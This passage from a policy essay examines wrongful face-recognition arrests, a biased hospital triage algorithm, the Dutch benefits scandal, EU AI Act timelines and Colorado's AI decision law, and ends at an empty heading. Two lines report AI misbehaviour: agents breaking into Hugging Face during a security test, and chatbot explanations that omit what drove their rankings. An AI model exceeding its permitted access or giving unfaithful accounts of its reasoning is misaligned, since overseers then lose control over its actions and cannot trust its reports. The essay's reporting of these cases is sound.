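Police policies and official disclaimers warned officers that a match was not enough for an arrest. The defined use was to produce a lead for officers to check, but in the cases Yu and Wessler describe, officers checked very little. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted.

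Some of the checks were also worthless. Police put the person the software had found into a photo line-up beside people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the lookalike. The software and the witness both relied on the same resemblance, so the line-up did not independently confirm the match. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups contaminated in this way.

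Kimberlee Williams's case shows how people can use a narrow system outside its defined use. After a series of frauds at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. The bank told one police force that software had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how, and told two others only that the suspect had been "recognized". She had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail.

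Osorio's case shows that a person harmed by a system can cite a written limit on its use in a lawsuit. He spent time in jail over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that his complaint cites the department's policy, which treats face recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and let Osorio's suit against the detective proceed. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable.

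In another case, over Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno, the officer testified in January 2026 that a face recognition match needed corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update. Detroit changed its rules as part of a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. This rule defines the use more tightly, so a contaminated line-up can no longer be the only support for a match in a warrant request.

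### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In the American hospital case, staff used the algorithm much as its makers intended. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial product that selected patients for programmes offering extra nurses and appointments. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the algorithm's scores. The disadvantage to Black patients arose like this:

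1. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. The developers needed something they could measure, so they trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.
3. The algorithm made this prediction from insurance records, such as diagnoses, medicines and past costs. The developers left out race.
4. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to worse treatment by doctors and lower trust in them.
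5. The algorithm therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.
6. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so many Black patients who missed the cut-off were sicker than white patients who passed it.

The usual test for bias would have missed this because the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Those with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, whichever group they were in. The algorithm predicted costs as its developers intended, and the fault was in treating cost as a measure of need. The researchers found this fault only by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health.

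They then trained three new algorithms on the same kinds of records, changing only what each had to predict. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
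| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group, but made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might therefore have preferred the original algorithm. Choosing between them means deciding what the programme is for, which the phrase "finding high-risk patients" leaves unclear.

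The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study's better-known figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that removed the whole gap in health, not from the manufacturer's trial.

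Doctors did little to correct the bias. They made many of the final choices about whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

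This is strong evidence of the second grade, which covers errors in live use. The hospital was using the scores on real patients, but the researchers did not establish that any particular patient became sicker because they did not get extra care.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that applicants without it could get a higher score for that reason. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores without being told why the model had selected them.

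The check ruined parents because of how the authority and the courts applied the law. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 in a year and the benefit covered €8,000, the parent had to pay the other €2,000. If the parent could prove paying only €1,500, the authority could demand the full €8,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials also treated many mistakes as fraud and refused those parents an affordable repayment plan.

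Some of the worst treatment started with officials rather than the model. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the authority's handling of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. Officials suspected the agency of fraud and stopped the families' benefits without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. Many of the parents had a migrant background.

Across the whole scandal, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and those on low incomes or with migrant backgrounds were hit especially hard. The government resigned over it in January 2021. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised about 40,000 as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, or about €1.2 billion in total before any payment for larger losses. These totals include families whom officials identified without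 the model, so they do not measure the harm it did.

If the authority had chosen applications to check at random, the repayment rule would still have driven families into debt, but foreign nationals would not have been more likely to be checked because of their nationality. The model therefore mainly affected who was exposed to the rule. A more accurate model would have helped some parents who had made no mistake, but not the parent who was €500 short.

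### What the defined use gave investigators

None of the three defined uses prevented the harm, but they made it easier to establish what had gone wrong. NIST could test 189 face recognition algorithms because they all had to decide whether two faces matched. Relins and Birks point out that users of a narrow system can learn from findings about such systems elsewhere, because the task stays the same.

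The hospital algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, so the researchers could count patients' illnesses and show that it did this badly for Black patients. An identifiable manufacturer could also check the result and change the product. In the Dutch case, the model had a list of inputs, and the country's data protection authority could ask whether nationality belonged on it. The regulator concluded that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

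To do any of this, investigators needed access as well as a defined use. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on patients' later health, and they note that outsiders can rarely examine commercial algorithms so closely. The people harmed had much less access. A Black patient with a low score had no reason to suspect that a white patient with fewer illnesses had been put forward, and Kimberlee Williams learned only later that software had picked her out. The ACLU was still seeking accountability from the Maryland police nearly five years after her arrest.

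### Contesting what a chatbot says

In one respect, chatbots are easier to test from outside than the hospital's algorithm, which outsiders could not run on two patients to compare the results. Anyone can send ChatGPT the same question in two dialects. The experiments on dialect, medical advice and care records all depended on this kind of access, and they found differences without the provider's help.

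That is more useful to researchers than to someone contesting a single answer. Suppose a woman describes her chest pain to a chatbot, which advises her to rest at home, but she is having a heart attack. She can keep a copy of the conversation. But the provider may never have said that the chatbot was meant to recognise an emergency, which would leave her no stated task to judge it against. There may be no published error rate for patients like her. If she asks again, she may get different advice, and by the time anyone investigates, the provider may have replaced the model.

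Her position would be stronger if a clinic had given her the chatbot to sort urgent cases from routine ones. The clinic would have chosen the task, and she could ask what tests it had done and who had approved the results. A defined task can matter a lot even when the system is general-purpose. In the humanities grants case, the plaintiffs had the exact question that a DOGE employee had put to ChatGPT, and they sued the government that had acted on the answers.

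It is also easier to separate the system's part in a decision from the official's when the system produces a match than when it writes a summary. Osorio can point to a match and ask what other evidence the detective had. If a summary left out the soldiers' second visit, an asylum applicant would first have to find out that the summary existed, and then show that the official's doubts came from it and not from the transcript.

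## The EU AI Act: from intended purpose to general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. Under such a law, a manufacturer's duties depend on what it says its product is for. This works better for a face-matching system than for a chatbot sold for almost any use. Lawmakers have since added rules for general-purpose models, but the rules that would help most people harmed by such a model do not apply until December 2027.

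### A draft built on intended purpose

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains how much European law depends on a product's purpose. A synthetic fabric that drains and reinforces soil must meet one standard if its maker sells it for roads and another if for dams. A French court once cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers would have had no claim, but this one had bought the pony for competitions with a height limit.

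The Commission's draft applied the same approach to AI:

1. The provider specified the system's intended purpose.
2. If that purpose was on a list of sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or examining asylum claims, the system counted as high-risk.
3. The provider of a high-risk system had to test it in ways suited to its intended purpose, but no further than that purpose required.

A chatbot with no stated purpose would drop out at the second step, leaving its provider with almost no duties. Even if lawmakers had put chatbots on the list, testers would have had nothing to test them against at the third step. A missing use therefore worked more like an exemption under the draft, although Khlaaf sees it as a reason to doubt that a system is safe.

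Boine and Rolnick trace the gap to the kind of AI officials had in mind. Public debate in the late 2010s was about statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending from five or six facts about a defendant. The Commission set out its approach in a policy paper in February 2020. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which had no intended purpose, but the Commission kept to its plan. Lawmakers saw how large the gap was only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then added rules for general-purpose systems to a text designed around end uses, which Boine and Rolnick consider a poor fit.

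They also reject the assumption that an AI system's potential for harm depends only on where people use it. They are right that use is not the only factor, since a model that associates a dialect with laziness has that fault before anyone uses it. But the fault can lead to somebody being denied a job only when an employer uses the model to judge applicants, so it was reasonable to consider use in the draft.

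### The 2023 brief and the case against it

In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Mozilla and Yale tried to influence the final negotiations. Their brief, by Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023), *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, had more than 50 signatories, according to the AI Now Institute. It made five points:

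1. The law should cover every model versatile enough for many uses, including less fashionable ones such as speech recognisers.
2. These models carry risks of their own, such as hateful output and leaked personal data, which the companies building on them cannot remove.
3. The law should apply from the collection of training data onwards, because the original developer makes choices that its customers can neither see nor change.
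4. A developer should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.
5. Regulators should not rely on a narrow set of benchmarks, and should consult civil society and independent researchers about how to evaluate models.

The fourth point was aimed at a proposal from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council wanted to impose duties on original developers but exempt any that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data.

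The main argument against putting duties on the original developer is that the developer does not know how customers will use its model. If the full high-risk rules applied to every general-purpose model, a developer would have to test its model for hiring, lending and asylum decisions even if nobody used it for any of them. The brief concedes that nobody may be able to imagine all of a model's uses, and that it is difficult to ensure a model works for all of them. Unlike the developer, the customer knows its own applicants or patients and often has the records needed for a test. Open-ended duties would also be hardest on small developers and those who give their models away.

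This is a good argument against requiring developers to prove that a model is safe for every use, but a much weaker one against requiring them to look for faults that appear in many uses and disclose what they find. A council that repeated Rickman's test could discover that Gemma played down women's care needs, but it could not find out what in Google's training had caused this.

The brief goes too far in the other direction when it claims that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". A landlord can leave personal statements out of the model's input, and a hospital can leave out a patient's income. Developers and deployers can each prevent harms that the other cannot, and the final law gives duties to both.

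### What the final law asks of model providers

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, but kept the definition of intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which prints the amended text, shows that a system's purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises its chatbot to recruiters would therefore struggle to argue that hiring was never part of its purpose, even if its terms of use forbid that use.

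The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which does not cover the systems built on them. A system such as ChatGPT is classified like any other product, so it is high-risk only if its intended purpose puts it on the Act's high-risk list. The company that makes the underlying model has separate duties, even if it never sells the model on its own, because putting a model into a product on the market normally counts as releasing it, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

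Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of its tests, for regulators
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

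The documentation must list the tasks that the model is meant to perform and, where applicable, the methods used to detect bias in its data. A provider can satisfy the first requirement without defining a specific use, by listing tasks as broad as writing, analysis and coding. It must also record the tests it ran, but the Act does not specify which tasks it must test or which groups' results it must compare, so a provider could meet all four duties without checking whether its model treats two dialects alike.

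Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate others. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

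The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through products built on those models. The definition covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to safety, so it could include large-scale discrimination.

### Duties that come with a use

A company that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties than the provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, the company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also does so if it changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. This last rule is the Act's main way of dealing with products that have no defined purpose, because it makes whoever supplies the purpose responsible for it.

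*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often less tidy than the roles in the Act. One company may adapt a model, a second build it into office software, and a third use that software to sort job applications.

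The original provider must normally help a new one by supplying documentation, describing known faults and giving access for testing. In 2026, the European Union set out this duty in more detail and introduced fines for breaching it. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The disclaimer that Gebru, Hanna and colleagues opposed can therefore still free a developer from helping a company that has put its product to a sensitive use, though not from its duties for the model itself.

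Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The deployer must then report the result to the authorities.

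Of the documents the Act requires, this one comes closest to defining a use and identifying the people at risk. Its weakness is that the deployer has to describe the likely harms but not measure them. A council could write that a summariser might treat men and women differently without running Rickman's test to find out whether it does.

Some sensitive uses escape these requirements because a system on the high-risk list loses that status if it poses no significant risk, for instance when it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. An EU country that copied the Home Office's asylum summariser might claim this exception, since an official still decides each case. The provider would have to document its reasoning and register the system, but nobody would have to test whether officials notice what a summary leaves out. Relins and Birks's warning about output that looks like routine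 paperwork applies here too.

### A job applicant ranked by a chatbot

Suppose a warehouse company receives 400 applications for 20 jobs. A manager asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs, although the chatbot's terms forbid using it to select staff. The company interviews the top 40 and sends a standard rejection to an applicant ranked 290th.

The high-risk list includes selecting job applicants, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The exception for preparatory work would not help the company, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes predicting how well someone will do a job.

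The chatbot was probably not high-risk when its provider released it, because the terms excluded ranking applicants. The company appears to have changed the chatbot's purpose by asking it to do this, which would make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

The company could object that it only typed a request and modified nothing. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* notes that the concept of intended purpose is a poor fit for products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. But Article 25 explicitly mentions general-purpose systems, and people usually give such a system a new purpose by asking it to do something else. The courts have not yet been able to settle the question because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

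Once they do, and if the company is indeed the new provider, the position will be roughly this:

| Who | What they owe the rejected applicant |
|---|---|
| The warehouse company, as deployer | Notice that it uses a high-risk system in selecting staff and, on request, an explanation of the system's role in the decision |
| The warehouse company, as provider | Nothing directly, but it must test and document the system, arrange human oversight and register it |
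| The chatbot's provider | Nothing under the AI Act |

The company could do some of the testing itself by submitting the same CVs twice, changing only the names, and comparing the rankings. If it used different CVs for each group, it would need about 900 per group, by the formula used earlier, to have a good chance of detecting that the chatbot shortlisted 20% of one group and 15% of the other. But it could not document how the chatbot's developer had chosen and checked the training data, and the developer's terms free the developer from the duty to help. Another part of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model for it, but the developer could argue that it never agreed to supply one for hiring.

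The company would probably have to stop using the chatbot for this task, which seems reasonable. But this would only happen if a manager with a chatbot subscription realised that one request had made the company a provider.

Providers of high-risk systems must take foreseeable misuse into account, and a chatbot's provider can easily foresee that busy managers will ask the chatbot to rank CVs. But this duty covers only high-risk systems, and the provider's terms keep its chatbot out of that category. So even a provider that knows many customers ignore the terms has little reason under these rules to test the chatbot for hiring.

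The applicant already has some protection under other laws. European data protection law restricts significant decisions made by software alone, and it could apply if the manager simply followed the ranking. Equality law forbids discrimination whether or not a computer was involved, and it can require the employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant produces evidence suggesting it. But an applicant who does not know that a chatbot ranked the CVs has little chance of finding such evidence. A private company hiring warehouse staff also does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, although a town council would.

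### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act largely leaves the details of how model providers can meet their duties to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it that year, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each one, they decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, evaluate the model and report their findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

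The Code's requirements on discrimination are weaker. It lists discrimination among the examples that a signatory may consider when looking for further systemic risks. A signatory that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination does not have to evaluate the model for it. The first draft, from November 2024, had put large-scale discrimination on the main list.

Civil society groups objected that the change made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The Act's own preamble supports their concern, since it mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models may pose. The second point of the 2023 brief is also relevant, because a bias in a widely used model reaches every product built on it. If several large employers use the same model to rank applicants, they may all reject a person it ranks low.

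The best reply is that, under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and prejudice is not specific to powerful models. Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice even in GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. A defender of the Code could add that discrimination happens in hiring, lending and public services, where the high-risk rules require companies to look for it.

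The first half of this reply is fair, but it omits that Hofmann and colleagues also found more hidden prejudice in larger models than in smaller ones, so the problem may well grow with capability. The second half depends on the high-risk rules being in force. Until then, no part of the Act requires the developer or the employer to check whether a model ranks job applicants fairly.

### What applies in December 2026

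The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
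| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most rules on telling people about AI |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and asylum (postponed by 16 months) |
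| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (postponed by a year) |

The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, that month and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the Code instead, but following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

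Under the omnibus, a high-risk system already in use before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the rules until somebody significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore keep using it for years after 2027 without telling applicants. Products built on general-purpose models may lose this exemption sooner, because providers keep replacing the models, but whether a new model counts as a significant change in design is debatable.

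The European Union has also made it easier to test for bias. Providers and deployers of any AI system or model may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. Previously the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The warehouse company could now use such data to check its rankings, under strict safeguards. But the new article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

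The new ban on intimate images departs from the idea of intended purpose. Its rule on missing safeguards applies to a general-purpose system regardless of its purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

For adults, however, the ban covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear. These would seem to fall outside the ban, as would a picture with a headscarf removed.

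Critics of the omnibus disagree about what is wrong with it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are pressing EU leaders for full enforcement. Raposo may be right that some of the paperwork is excessive, but the delay also postponed the applicant's right to know about the ranking, which an employer could satisfy with one sentence in an email.

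### Enforcement so far

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

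The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission appears not to have fined any model provider by early December.

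These incidents involve the kinds of risk that the Code requires signatories to assess. Nothing comparable is yet known about discrimination. The AI Office supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model, but national authorities supervise companies that use these systems to rank applicants.

Those authorities are less prepared. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) notes that anyone can now complain to the AI Office about a system it supervises. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcing the Act.

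## Proposals to tie general-purpose AI to defined uses

Under the AI Act, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a sensitive use becomes responsible for it, but the main rules do not apply until December 2027. Several American states impose duties on organisations that let AI influence important decisions about people. Other proposals would keep general-purpose models out of policing for now, bind a trained model to its original purpose, confine it to one subject, or replace it with narrower tools. Each would address some of the harms in the earlier cases but not others.

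### Duties that come with a decision

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. An organisation that uses an AI system in such a decision owes duties to the person concerned if the system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, even if a human made the final choice.

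In Colorado, the applicant whom a chatbot ranked 290th for a warehouse job would be in this position:

1. The company must tell applicants beforehand that it uses AI in selecting staff. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played.
3. On request, it must name the system, its version and its developer, and list the kinds of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied this information.
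4. The applicant can ask the company to correct factual errors in that data.
5. The applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the original evidence, such as the CV, and have the authority to overturn the result. The company has to offer this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must also know the main factors behind the system's output. An employer could get these from a program that scores five listed facts. A chatbot can only generate an explanation, which may leave out what determined the ranking, as Turpin and colleagues found. Someone reviewing a chatbot's ranking would therefore have to read the CV afresh, which the applicant would probably prefer.

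The right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If a landlord's model rated a tenant "unreliable" because of their dialect, the tenant could correct a wrong income figure but not the rating. The act also largely exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, so a Colorado benefits office using a summariser like the Home Office's might have no duties to claimants under the act. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover care records like those in Rickman's study, because it excludes inferences that materially influence a decision, and calling a woman "independent" is arguably such an inference.

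Developers must tell their customers what a system is for, what its known limits are and when they have significantly updated it, but only if they marketed, configured or licensed the system for such decisions. They are liable under the state's discrimination laws only for uses they intended or agreed to. A chatbot provider whose terms forbid using it for hiring would probably not have to give the warehouse company any documentation, much as under the AI Act.

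The act does not require anyone to test for bias. It replaced a 2024 law that did more to prevent discrimination. According to the law firm Davis Polk, legislators dropped that law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. The remaining protections mostly help people after a decision has gone against them, and they have to ask for a correction or a human review.

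Only the attorney general can enforce the act, although people can still sue under older discrimination law. The attorney general must normally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before going to court. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time post.

The detailed rules were still in dispute in late October. The attorney general's August draft had extended duties to "midstream developers", companies between the original developer and the deployer (Byte Back, 2026). Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and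 intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations argued for stronger rules.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. According to AI Law Tracker, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has applied to AI in employment since January 2026.

| State | When the rules apply | What a rejected job applicant gets |
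|---|---|---|
| Colorado | AI materially influenced the decision | An explanation within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, a human review |
| California | AI substantially replaced human judgement, at businesses above a certain size or that handle a lot of personal data | Information about how the system reached its output and, in some cases, a way to opt out or appeal |
| Illinois | An employer used AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal | Notice that the employer used AI, and a discrimination claim if its use had a discriminatory effect |

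California's rules give businesses an unusual incentive to define a system's use. A business does not have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the system only to assess how well someone could do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception would need evidence that the system works, so it would have to decide what the system is for and test it. Illinois creates a similar incentive, because an employer that has tested its ranking tool is less likely to lose a discrimination case.

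All three laws would cover allocative harm in employment, such as the loss of a job, and Colorado's and California's also cover housing. They do little for a woman with chest pain who asks a chatbot what to do, because nobody is making a decision about her. Colorado's second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, covers consumer chatbots and requires general-purpose services to estimate users' ages, protect minors and respond to crises, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Those duties apply whatever people use the product for.

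### Federal attempts to override the states

Colorado's earlier law never took effect. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued over it in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

The federal government had also been pressing the states to hold back on regulating AI. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Lowenstein says the order complicates companies' planning. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and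 in late November Zweifel-Keegan still expected both Colorado's and California's rules to start on January 1.

Supporters of a single federal rule usually argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different ones. The table gives this argument some support, since a manager who reads a chatbot's ranking of applicants before deciding could be covered in Colorado but exempt in California. But removing the state laws without replacing them would leave applicants with only general discrimination law and no notice that a chatbot was involved.

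### A pause for police forces

Relins and Birks, researchers at the University of Leeds, propose keeping general-purpose AI out of operational policing until there is evidence that it works there. They make four recommendations that build on one another.

Relins and Birks first want official guidance to state which of its provisions apply to narrow AI and which to general-purpose AI. A system would count as general-purpose if it used a general-purpose model at any step. Suppose a language model picks out names and injuries from free-text reports, and a conventional program uses them to calculate a risk score. The score looks like the output of a narrow system, but it will be wrong if the model misses an injury. Relins and Birks are right that testing the scoring program alone would miss this error. Their rule is too broad, though, because the extraction step has right answers that a force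 can check. Once a force has checked that step, it makes little sense to treat the system like one that writes intelligence assessments.

They then recommend that forces choose a narrow tool whenever they have the data and expertise to build one. A force that chooses a general-purpose model instead would have to record why no narrow tool was suitable. They accept that there will often be no suitable narrow tool, because the task is too new or labelled data does not exist. Given the wrongful arrests described earlier, forces should not assume a tool is safe because it is narrow. They should still test both tools on the same past cases, since the narrow one may make more mistakes or distribute them less fairly.

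The third recommendation is the pause, which would last until researchers had developed evaluation methods for particular policing tasks and had enough findings to describe how the models behave in them. Relins and Birks argue that this work has to come before deployment, because a force that has spent the money, trained its staff and publicly promised savings will find it very hard to withdraw a tool, whatever the evidence shows.

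They also argue that findings from other settings carry over poorly, so each deployment must produce its own evidence under operational conditions. But a force that is not allowed to use a model operationally seems unable to collect that evidence. It could address this with a shadow trial, in which the model summarises live reports but no decision-maker sees the summaries. Researchers would compare the summaries with the original reports while officers worked as usual. A shadow trial cannot measure how officers respond to the summaries, so the force would also need experiments with closed cases.

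"Sufficient" evidence also has to be defined numerically. If reviewers checked 300 summaries of child-protection reports and found no serious omissions, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of such omissions was below about 1%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often officers make serious omissions when they write the summaries themselves. Getting the same assurance for reports about families who speak English as a second language would mean checking another 300 summaries from that group. Small forces have good reason to share this work, which would be considerable for one of them alone but modest for a national body.

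Relins and Birks's last recommendation is for an independent body to do the work. It would decide which uses police forces may adopt, set conditions, and withdraw permission if a new version of the model made the old evidence out of date. They want it to be independent of police forces, the government and vendors, since all three have reasons to want a favourable result. It would also publish its methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them. They acknowledge that no country has such a body. Britain's new national centre for AI in policing, Police.AI, has the national scale they describe but lacks some of the powers.

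A pause could delay help with paperwork, which takes up a large share of officers' time. Relins and Birks themselves think that general-purpose models could find patterns in records that forces lack the staff to read. They also note that individual staff have driven much of the uptake so far, so some officers would probably keep using chatbots unofficially. A force would have to enforce the pause on its own staff as well as on its suppliers.

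The proposal targets errors in live use by public bodies, such as an omitted injury or a biased description, and it would suit asylum and social care as well as policing. A regulator with these powers could have made the Home Office find out, before the rollout, whether officials notice gaps in a summary. The proposal would not have protected the women whose pictures Grok altered, because no public body was involved.

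### Purpose limits on trained models

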